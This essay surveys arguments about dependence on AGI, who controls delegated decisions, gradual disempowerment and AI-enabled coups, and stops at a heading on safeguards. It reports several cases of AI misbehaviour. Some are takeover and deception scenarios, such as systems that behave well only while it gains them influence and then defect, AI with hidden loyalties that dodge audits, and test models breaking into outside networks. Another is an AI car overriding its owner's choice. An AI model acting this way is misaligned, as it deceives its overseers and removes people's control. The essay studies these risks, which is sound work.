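# Over-reliance on AGI and control of key decisions: existential threat or social disruption?

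## What it means to depend on AI and who controls a decision

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. If anyone builds it, doctors, companies, courts and governments will have a reason to hand it their decisions, because many of those decisions will be better. People might then become unable to manage without AGI, and the power to decide might pass to AI systems or to the few people who command them. Some writers consider these outcomes as serious as human extinction. Others expect a hard period for jobs, skills and institutions, followed by recovery.

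This disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to writers using "dependence", "control" and "existential" to mean different things.

### How close current systems are to AGI

AGI has competing definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Google DeepMind defines levels of AGI, rating how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. The 2025 update of those levels still rated current systems as "emerging" AGI, not yet "competent", as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?*. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how well it performs.

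The same system can qualify as AGI under one of these definitions and fail under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric definitions, graded schemes of capability and measures like Chollet's. Economic definitions gave no clear result because there was too little evidence that AI had replaced human labour. The author did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to the systems of late 2026. Even so, better test results will not settle a disagreement between people who are measuring different things.

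Test results have also become much better. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of the moment AGI was created that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 99.9% with an OpenAI-specific software layer and 62.7% with a neutral one. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, described meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI. Some philosophers would be more willing to use the term. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the argument that we infer general intelligence in other people from what they do and say, without looking inside their heads, and should not ask more of machines. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's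 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

A more useful measure here is the one used by METR, a nonprofit that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR updated it on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

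Models do less well on tasks that require judgment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful, and to score philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the likely reason: developers can train a model much more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer than on tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to show. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter task lengths than the benchmarks do, and that the gap is growing.

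This unevenness probably matters more than the label when people hand over decisions. People can delegate (give a decision or task to an AI system, with or without a right to overrule it) without waiting for AGI. Where success takes a long time to show, people will also be slow to notice that the system is wrong.

### A hospital that cannot do without its AI

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys an AI system to read chest scans. Its doctors, working alone, read 90 scans in 100 correctly, and the AI reads 96 correctly. The managers think the hospital would not be safe to run if it read fewer than 85 in 100 correctly.

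Reliance means using the AI's reading to reach a diagnosis, which is sensible on these figures. Over-reliance means following the AI more than its reliability justifies. Suppose the developer trained the system mostly on adults, and it reads only 70 of 100 children's scans correctly, while doctors read 88 correctly. The system's average accuracy across all patients would not show this gap. A doctor who accepts its reading of a child's scan as readily as an adult's is over-relying on it, even though accepting its readings that readily serves her adult patients well.

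The meaning of "reliable" also matters, because a system that can get an answer right may not get it right every time. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. This stricter kind of score is the relevant one for a hospital that reads scans all day.

A hospital depends on its AI if it could not do the work acceptably without it. Suppose that after five years the supplier withdraws the system in a contract dispute, and the doctors now read only 75 scans in 100 correctly. That is below the hospital's own minimum, so it has to send patients elsewhere. This happens even though the AI was right 96 times in 100 until its last day and nobody had trusted it too much on adult scans. Making the system more accurate would not have helped. If anything, a better system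 tends to increase dependence, because the case for paying to maintain an alternative gets weaker every year.

The fall from 90 to 75 is an example of deskilling. Doctors lost an ability through disuse, and trainees who arrived after the AI never learned it. Deskilling can make a hospital dependent on AI, but so can a shortage of staff. If a hospital dismissed two thirds of its radiologists, the rest might read scans as well as ever but be too few to read them all. Refresher training can restore lost skills, but it would not fix this shortage. A hospital whose doctors have lost skills can still avoid dependence if a neighbouring hospital has the staff to take over the work.

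The hospital may depend on a particular supplier as well as on AI in general. If three suppliers sell equally good systems and the hospital could switch in a week, it still cannot do without AI, but no single company has much power over it. If there is only one supplier, that company can make demands by threatening to withdraw the system.

### Who controls the diagnosis

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to read scans, but the law requires a consultant to make every diagnosis and sign it before treatment starts. The consultant has formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision. Effective control is the actual power to change the outcome. She has it if she would notice the AI's mistakes and could change a patient's treatment by writing down a different diagnosis. If she has only forty seconds for each scan, no grounds of her own for doubting the AI, and a long form to fill in whenever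 she overrules it, her signature will nearly always follow the AI's reading, and patients would get much the same treatment without her.

She can also lose control without noticing. Suppose the system sorts the scans and sends her only those it marks as suspicious. She can overrule it on any scan she sees, but the sorting has already decided what happens to the patients whose scans she never sees. The system then has agenda control, which is power over which options reach the people who choose.

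*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on how AI could lead to catastrophe, describes the same split at the scale of a civilisation. People and institutions might hand over one consequential decision after another, each time for good reasons, until "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". On the preprint's account, human control requires a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which the AI works. It does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. By that standard, a hospital in which no doctor looks at a scan could still be under human control, provided that its board audits the system, can change its instructions and could really replace it. A board that depends on the system in the way described above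 would not meet this standard, because it would not dare to use its right to replace the system.

If the consultant has lost control, the hospital's managers may have gained it, since they choose the score above which a scan counts as suspicious and can raise it in a winter when beds are short. Control may also have passed to the developer, which can alter the model overnight in an update, or to a government, if it licenses such systems and can order the developer to put some patients ahead of others. In all these cases people still decide, but they are not the people who sign off on the decision. Control has passed to the AI system only if its outputs determine what happens and nobody can, in practice, change its aims, correct it or switch it off.

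These arrangements may look identical to the patient, but they call for quite different remedies. Better engineering of the AI might help with a system that nobody can correct. It would not stop a manager from quietly raising the threshold, because the system is then doing what its user wants. Alignment usually means the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves want, so in the hospital it matters who those people are.

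### What makes a catastrophe existential

None of the hospital's troubles would be an existential catastrophe, however badly its patients fared. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 applied it to outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* keeps both criteria but specifies potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Ord uses "humanity" loosely, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes his explanation that he does not mean to exclude other animals or whatever may succeed *Homo sapiens*.

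Extinction is therefore only one case. Ord adds a collapse of civilisation from which nobody can recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation stands but is stuck in a terrible form. Lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse, is what the cases share. Scholars still argue over the details. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the term by what actually gets lost or by what one could expect, beforehand, to lose. But the definitions yield three questions to put to any scenario about AI:

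- How many people does it affect? The hospital fails here at once. All the world's hospitals together would be another matter.
- How badly does it affect them? The loss has to be a drastic one, of humanity's prospects and not just of its comfort.
- Can they recover? If every hospital on Earth depended on AI but medical schools could train a new generation of doctors in fifteen years, the loss of the AI would be a terrible social disruption, meaning serious harm from which a society can still recover.

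The question about recovery is the hardest to answer with evidence, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer some notation that shows why. They write H_agency(t) for the effective influence that humans have at time t, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Separately, they write Q_agency for the probability that people keep meaningful influence or get it back, given some AI-driven process F. The probability of losing it for good is then

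P(E_agency | F) = 1 − Q_agency,

where E_agency is the permanent loss. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the authors offer H_agency as shorthand and not as a calibrated scale. Still, the two can come apart. A society that has handed its hospitals to AI and kept its medical schools may have a low H and a high Q. One that still runs everything itself, while it dismantles every means of taking decisions back, may have a high H and a low Q. Surveys of how much people lean on AI today bear on H. They do not establish Q, and a claim of permanence, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, needs evidence beyond what would show severe or prolonged harm. Nor, on their account, must the loss begin with a disaster: a large, healthy and prosperous population could lose its influence for good.

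Some authors instead use "existential" for a threat to what makes a life human. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay written in the first wave of alarm over ChatGPT, argues that people who leave everyday judgments to algorithms, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, will gradually lose the capacity to make them. They will also lose chance encounters, and students will lose some of the practice in critical thinking that writing assignments give them. The essay accepts that humanity would survive these losses but argues that life would be poorer. It dismissed catastrophe partly because AI could not plan its own goals or reach critical systems. That argument is weaker now that frontier models have broken into outside networks during tests in 2026, as Live Science recounts, but the essay's point about judgment does not depend on it.

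Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, tries to join the two senses. He imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes much better decisions than people do. A person can then decide for herself and do worse, or submit to the AGI. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot manage their own affairs, with all of humanity as the ward. In his scenario, people lose their skills, institutions come to prefer the AGI's decisions, and the decline becomes irreversible. He calls this an existential risk on the stated assumption that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, the capacity to determine the course of one's own life. He supports that assumption with the case of the "happy slave", whose contentment would not justify his captivity. A reader who thinks a wise guardian differs from a slave owner can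 accept the rest of the story and still not consider the outcome a catastrophe.

### Where the four views part

Some people think handing decisions to AI could itself end human control. They describe a process called gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, and people lose their influence without any takeover. Others fear the few people who would command the AI, because they might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. A third group thinks dependence becomes an existential threat only if the AI is misaligned, because people who depend on an aligned AI can still use it to get what they want, including taking back decisions. Still others expect serious disruption followed by adaptation.

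The disagreement depends partly on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Does relying on AI weaken people's abilities so much that they could not resume the work? Does a person who only approves an AI's proposals still decide anything? Would those who control the AI still have to answer to everyone else? Could a society take back control of its decisions if it wanted to? The disagreement also depends on a value judgment about whether people who live long, prosperous lives with no say over their future have suffered a catastrophe.

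## The view that handing over decisions could itself end human control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and published a shorter version, *Position* (2025), at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They describe a future in which people lose their say because AI has become more useful than they are to companies, governments and even their own friends. In this future, nobody uses AI as a weapon and no AI system deceives its makers and then seizes power, which are the two scenarios that most writing about AI catastrophe describes.

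### Why institutions serve people

Economies, governments and other large institutions mostly give people things they want, such as food, roads and medicine. Kulveit and colleagues call such institutions "aligned", a word researchers more often apply to AI systems. They argue that this alignment is not automatic and has two sources.

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote or choose which companies to buy from, which the paper calls explicit influence. They also have implicit influence, even when they aren't trying to exert any, because institutions need their labour and thought. A factory owner who underpays everyone loses his workers, and a government that lets its population fall ill ends up with fewer taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. The paper argues that we underrate implicit influence because no society has ever been without it.

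People who hold this view accept that governments have seized property, taken away rights and organised genocides. But even the worst regimes needed people to work and fight for them, so people kept some influence, and a regime that could not meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly governments can treat people.

If institutions need less human work and thought, people lose their implicit influence directly, and their explicit influence weakens too. A woman who has lost her wage has less to spend, so companies have less reason to find out what she wants to buy. She can still vote, but officials no longer depend on people like her for revenue or staff, and an AI system may have drawn up the options those officials choose from.

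AI would also make existing faults worse. Some companies already make money by harming their customers, for instance by getting them hooked on a game. If such a company asks a very capable AI system to raise revenue, the system will probably find more ways to hook people than the current staff have.

### Four pressures to adopt AI

People might go along with all this because each step makes sense to whoever takes it. *Gradual Disempowerment* identifies four pressures towards adopting AI, and an accounting firm can illustrate all four.

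Competition is the most familiar reason for handing decisions to AI. If a firm's rivals use AI to prepare tax returns for a tenth of the price, the firm has to do the same or lose its clients. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) compares a company that refuses to use AI with a clothing maker that still uses manual looms.

AI is also much easier to scale up than a human workforce. The firm would need years to train fifty more accountants, but it could run fifty more copies of a program the same afternoon if it could pay for the computing power.

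Regulation also has gaps. Rules on who may sign a set of accounts, and who is liable for mistakes in them, assume that an accountant did the work. The firm may have automated most of that work before anyone rewrites the rules.

The fourth pressure is falling investment in human skill, which can start before AI is able to do the job. A student who expects AI to do the accounting by the time she graduates will study something else, and a firm that expects the same will take on fewer trainees. That leaves fewer good accountants, so AI becomes the better choice even if it turns out worse than everyone expected.

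On this view, people and firms that resist these pressures will eventually lose out to those that do not. The same competition could also lead the economy to stop serving people. Most people get their spending money from wages, and companies make what people with money want. As companies shift their spending from wages to machines, they have more reason to supply one another instead of households.

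### More money and a smaller share

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of influence falls, from absolute disempowerment, in which they become unable to secure what they need.

An invented example illustrates how people could lose influence without anyone getting poorer. Suppose people direct 95 units of a country's yearly spending and AI systems direct the other 5, for instance by ordering chips, electricity and parts for automated companies. Spending directed by people grows by 2% a year, and spending directed by AI grows by 20%. After *t* years, people's share of the total is

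s(t) = (95 × 1.02^t) / (95 × 1.02^t + 5 × 1.20^t).

| Year | Spending people direct | Spending AI directs | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 116 | 31 | 79% |
| 20 | 141 | 192 | 42% |
| 30 | 172 | 1,187 | 13% |

After 20 years, people direct about 49% more spending than at the start, but their share of the total has fallen from 95% to about 42%. Spending directed by AI overtakes theirs during the nineteenth year. If AI had started with 1 unit in 100 instead of 5, it would have done so only about ten years later. The gap between the two growth rates therefore matters more than AI's initial share.

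These rates are not a forecast, and growth of 20% a year cannot continue forever. The meaning of "direct" also matters, because if people can see what the AI is buying and stop it, they have delegated the spending but still control it.

Whether people should mind a smaller share depends on what they want to buy. Someone with 49% more money can buy more clothes and take more holidays, but she may not be able to buy more influence over an election or a planning decision, because that depends on how much everyone else spends. She may also be unable to buy more land or electricity if automated companies are bidding for the same supply. If the price of housing, food and power doubled over those 20 years, people with 49% more to spend could afford about a quarter less of them than before.

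In this way, relative disempowerment could become absolute. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly go as far as human extinction, because people need substantial resources to live well and would have lost the means to claim them.

### Culture and the state

People have always created and passed on the songs, stories and beliefs that make up a culture. A belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out as it loses believers. AI can now write stories, recommend them to readers and discuss them with readers as a friend would. If AI systems create and spread most of a culture, harmful ideas could keep spreading however badly they affect people.

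For example, a company might earn money for every hour that people use its companion app. It tests many versions and finds that the most profitable one persuades users that their friends do not understand them. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it. A user could still delete the app, but by then she may trust only its advice.

States depend on their citizens to pay taxes, work and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say, a concern also raised about states that depend on oil revenue. Such a government could use AI to replace clerks and police officers who might refuse orders. It could also use AI to influence what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise, even if elections continued.

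States also face competition, and they may find it harder to resist than companies do. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who estimate that more autonomous weapons bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. The leaders might well automate, even though they would all prefer that every country automate less. The numbers are hypothetical, but the same problem arises whenever each side believes the other will not hold back.

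### How one loss leads to another

A society could probably repair a single loss of this kind. If AI pushed down wages, voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this remedy would work once the losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they get the laws they want, they make more money to lobby with. Meanwhile, the voters who might object get more of their information from AI, and the government depends less on their taxes.

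The sixth and last claim is that people could in this way become unable "to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" in any of these systems. They would then have no means of regaining their influence, and the paper calls this outcome an existential catastrophe because it would be permanent. The paper also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Some other writers dispute this last point, and others expect people to resist long before they lose that much influence.

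People could lose control through confusion as well as incentives. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, suspected that people would lose track of millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen or intended.

### Pursuing what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019), six years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it can help a police force reduce reported crime more easily than it can help prevent crime. The police could lower reported crime by suppressing complaints and giving people a false sense of security.

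At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to design the corrections too, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Some states might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People really would be getting richer for a while, so even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

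METR found that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. That finding is consistent with the first part of this account, but it is not evidence about whether people could keep correcting the measures.

Christiano describes what could happen if researchers fail to align AI systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if researchers succeed. For example, an AI accountant that does exactly what its owner wants still puts human accountants out of work, and they lose the influence that came with being needed.

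The second half of Christiano's post describes a more abrupt loss of control. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while good behaviour gets them more of it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them could stop cooperating at once. Humans could also lose control quietly, when military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. This scenario is much closer to the conventional story of an AI takeover, so it gives less support to the claim that delegation is dangerous in itself.

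In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano also explained why people might not be able to go back. He said that by then most of the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems, which would not want the changes undone.

### Enfeeblement

Another argument is that people could become physically or mentally weaker because AI helps them or interferes with them, which Critch and Krueger (2020) call "human enfeeblement" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They worry that weakened people and institutions would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Nuclear weapons would be one example. The danger might then come from something other than AI, but AI would have left people less able to deal with it.

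Hendrycks and colleagues explain how a whole society might get into this position. As problems become faster-moving and more complex, people hand more of them to AI because it is convenient. The resulting world is harder for people to understand, and relying on AI even more may be the only practical way to manage it. People then have little reason to learn difficult skills. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that they may also lose the ability to recognise bad advice. Someone who has always let AI manage her money may not know enough to tell when it is making a mistake.

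Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment can each happen without the other. People could keep all their skills and still lose influence because AI does the same work more cheaply. They can also lose a skill without losing control of the work, as an aristocrat who cannot cook still decides what is for dinner. Enfeeblement matters most when people want to take a decision back, because they would have to be able to make it themselves.

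A decline in people's mental and social abilities is also easier to measure than most of what this view predicts. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills, so that people would notice a widespread decline when it began.

### Harms that build up until something breaks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. In the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the accumulative route, smaller harms from many AI systems build up and interact, making society less able to absorb shocks until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

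She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely, and badly secured household devices have given attackers ways into important networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Governments cannot organise a joint response because people no longer trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

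Researchers usually treat unemployment, disinformation and surveillance as social risks and study them separately from existential ones. Kasirzadeh argues that this separation could hide an existential risk. A bank regulator might judge a trading system safe, and an electricity regulator might judge a control system safe, without either considering what would happen if both systems failed in the same week.

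In Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions break down, whereas in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, they could keep working very well for some purpose other than people's welfare. A rising stock market would be evidence against Kasirzadeh's scenario but compatible with theirs.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread quickly, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody would ever recover from it. The world economy did recover from the pandemic's disruption. She acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs testing and proposes computer simulations of how the harms interact.

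### An AI that has people's interests at heart

Krook's argument about an AGI that acts as humanity's guardian applies even if institutions keep giving people what is good for them.

Krook uses the self-driving car to show how people might come to accept such a guardian. He cites an analysis of insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Because of figures like these, some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook then imagines a car with an AGI that its makers have programmed to prevent harm. Its owner wants to drive to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night, but the car refuses because the roads are dangerous. It may be right about the roads, but she can no longer choose whether to take the risk. Krook sees no obvious point at which she should start insisting on deciding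 for herself if AGI were also better at choosing her career and her partner.

Kulveit and colleagues fear institutions that stop providing what people want, whereas Krook's argument depends much more on how highly one values autonomy.

The comparison with guardianship also overlooks that a court can end a guardianship. Krook's best-known example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her affairs from 2008 until a court ended the arrangement in 2021. Humanity would have no equivalent of that court in Krook's scenario because he assumes that institutions would come to prefer AGI's decisions. The permanence of the loss depends largely on that assumption.

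### What researchers have measured

All these writers describe possible futures. Nobody has observed a society that has stopped needing its people, so the evidence covers only the early steps toward that.

Researchers have measured how well AI does particular tasks and, in some cases, how readily people hand tasks over to it. In one survey that Krook cites, 23.1% of students reported using ChatGPT to draft their assignments and homework. This is evidence of delegation, but it doesn't show whether those students have less influence over their own lives, let alone over society.

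*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, comes closer. It treats deferring to an AI as harmless in itself, and examines whether users end up with a distorted view of reality or value judgments that are not really their own. It also suggests how harm to individuals could become harm to society. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI working together. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, they will do a growing share of important work. This last step is an argument, not a finding of the study.

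The central claim, that institutions serve people largely because they need them, also rests on argument. It is plausible, and Kulveit and colleagues support it with history. But if people have always had this implicit influence, nobody can compare a society that has it with one that lacks it. Laws, habits and moral beliefs may also keep institutions serving people, and the argument does not establish how well they would do so on their own.

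Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment also leave much of the measurement to future research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists their priorities, which include distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the point beyond which lost influence becomes critical. The same paper says that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal framework, even in the narrower field of military AI. Without one, people can interpret the same rise in automation as either progress or lost control.

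The view also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing technology that advances without interruption while people gradually lose power. This seems a particular problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario. AI companies need working power grids, stable trade and investors, and in her scenario all of these are damaged for years before the final collapse.

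Sienicki and Sienicki's demand for separate evidence of permanence applies here too, because more automation does not show that people could never regain their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a passenger can reach her destination without flying the plane. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably ask what would keep AI systems serving people's interests once the institutions that use them no longer depended on people.

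Another expert in the *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* study imagined people handing more and more decisions to AI tools owned by just two companies. The users would become worse at thinking for themselves, and the companies' owners would gain influence over what the users did.

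## The view that the danger lies in the few people who command the AI

People could lose control of important decisions to other people, without any AI system malfunctioning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion and weapons design, far beyond anything available when the research institute Forethought published their report. Such AI might do exactly what its users want and still be dangerous, because it would have very few users.

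### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst rulers have needed people to work and fight for them. Davidson and colleagues emphasise that these people can refuse. A soldier can decline to fire on a crowd, and an official can leak an illegal order or deliberately lose the paperwork. A ruler who expects this has to avoid orders that too many people would reject.

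In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Davidson cites Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers had taken over the state but could not make the country work without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson thinks a regime with sufficiently powerful AI might not need that cooperation. Strikes would then lose much of their force. The ruler could replace the allies who helped him take power, so they could not restrain him either.

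The supply of AI workers could be enormous. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that the largest AI company will have enough computing power in 2030 for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is by then as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers. Even the lowest figure is as large as a big country's army.

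### Three risk factors

One risk factor in the report is an AI workforce that is loyal only to the leader of an institution. A president could ask for this openly, because leaders are supposed to give orders. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow the military to program robots to obey any order from the president as commander-in-chief. He thinks this would go against the intent of the Constitution, which limits the president's control over the military but doesn't provide for an army of robots. During a war or other emergency, a president could probably get such a system approved with much less scrutiny.

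AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think executives at a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, especially once AI had replaced the employees who might have noticed. Auditors might miss it because the company had better AI than they did, or because it gave them too little access. In tests reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), outside auditors did better once they knew whose interests to look for, but still missed most hidden loyalties.

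Davidson gave AXRP reasons to think this would be difficult. A company could never rule out that a test invented years later would expose it. Modern armed forces would also use hundreds of different AI systems and have their own experts check them for foreign interference, so one company might find it very hard to control them all.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could leave only one or two companies able to develop it, or a government could merge companies' projects for security. Access could also narrow within a company, which might reasonably keep a dangerous model from the public and most of its own staff to prevent terrorism, while its chief executive insisted on full access. A handful of people could then have abilities that nobody else has. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links this risk to Claude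 Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. But a developer has exclusive access to such an ability only until a rival catches up.

A rival might not catch up with the leader if AI began to improve itself. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional scenario in which an American company builds AI in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why even a small lead could then matter. If growth keeps speeding up, the ratio between the leader and its rivals grows, even if they all follow the same path.

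For example, suppose a company's output after *t* years is 8/(8 − t), so that it doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. If company A is half a year ahead of company B on this path, the ratio of their outputs is

A/B = (8 − t) / (7.5 − t).

A's output is about 7% larger than B's at the start, 33% larger after six years and twice as large after seven. If both companies doubled their output every four years instead, A would stay about 9% ahead. No real company could stay on the accelerating path for long, because its output would soon have to be infinite. But even a short period of such growth would favour whoever was ahead when it began.

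### Seizing power and accumulating it

Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, according to Davidson and colleagues. A head of state can also take control more slowly by filling the courts with loyalists and changing the law to remove limits on his power, which political scientists call democratic backsliding. Davidson's example on AXRP is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which many observers considered authoritarian by 2020. It is hard to say exactly when that changed. Davidson thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but much less so against backsliding.

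AI could help a government do this even if it never replaced a soldier. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax office can inspect only one return in a hundred. With cheap AI, it could inspect the return of everyone who donates to the opposition and leave the government's allies alone. The government might also use AI to replace staff at the electoral commission, whose job is partly to refuse its demands.

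A company could become dominant without breaking any law. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* gives the example of a developer that lets everyone use its AI but, because of how the market works, keeps almost all of the economic benefit. In a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, warned that a small group could gradually gain practical control over the world's political and economic decisions without a deliberate power grab. She was concerned about growing inequality and about AI making it harder for people to understand what is going on.

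These slower cases need more argument before they count as catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone who calls them catastrophes should explain how concentrated power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. It is easier to explain why nobody can correct it after a successful coup, because the new rulers have overpowered the people who could have corrected them. But a government might still tax a dominant company or break it up.

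### The advantage of having the best adviser

AI that solves problems well could help everyone, but it could also help one side at the expense of the others. Suppose a government is negotiating with a doctors' union, an opposition party and a neighbouring country. If they can all consult equally good AI, they may reach better agreements without any of them gaining an advantage. If only the government can consult it, the government will have a better idea of what each of the others would accept and which threats it can ignore. It might get only slightly more out of each negotiation, but it can use what it gains from one to put pressure on the next party, and after a few years the others may have little left to bargain with.

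It is unclear how soon AI will be this good at strategy. Davidson told AXRP, from memory, that a few studies had found AI to be nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive people. Filan expected that one of those studies would never be published. Davidson expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because developers cannot check a political plan as easily as a piece of code. This fits METR's finding about tasks that require judgment.

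Over-reliance could make the advantage of those who command the AI much larger. If most officials rely on one AI adviser, whoever controls it can mislead all of them at once. The officials would still have formal authority, but they would choose among options someone else had selected.

### How this differs from gradual disempowerment

| | Gradual disempowerment | A few people in command |
|---|---|---|
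| Who ends up in control? | Perhaps no person at all, because institutions run by AI no longer respond to people | One leader or a small group |
| How quickly? | Slowly, with no obvious turning point | Suddenly in a coup, or over years through backsliding or market dominance |
| Does anyone have to intend it? | No, competition is enough | Usually, though market dominance needs no plan to rule |

Davidson and colleagues think that in the most plausible scenarios, the people in the right-hand column begin by seeking much less than control of a country, and take more when the opportunity arises. The two processes could reinforce each other. For example, citizens whose taxes the government no longer needs will find it harder to resist a leader who is removing checks on his power. But stopping that leader would not prevent competing companies from replacing people with AI.

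### The proposed safeguards

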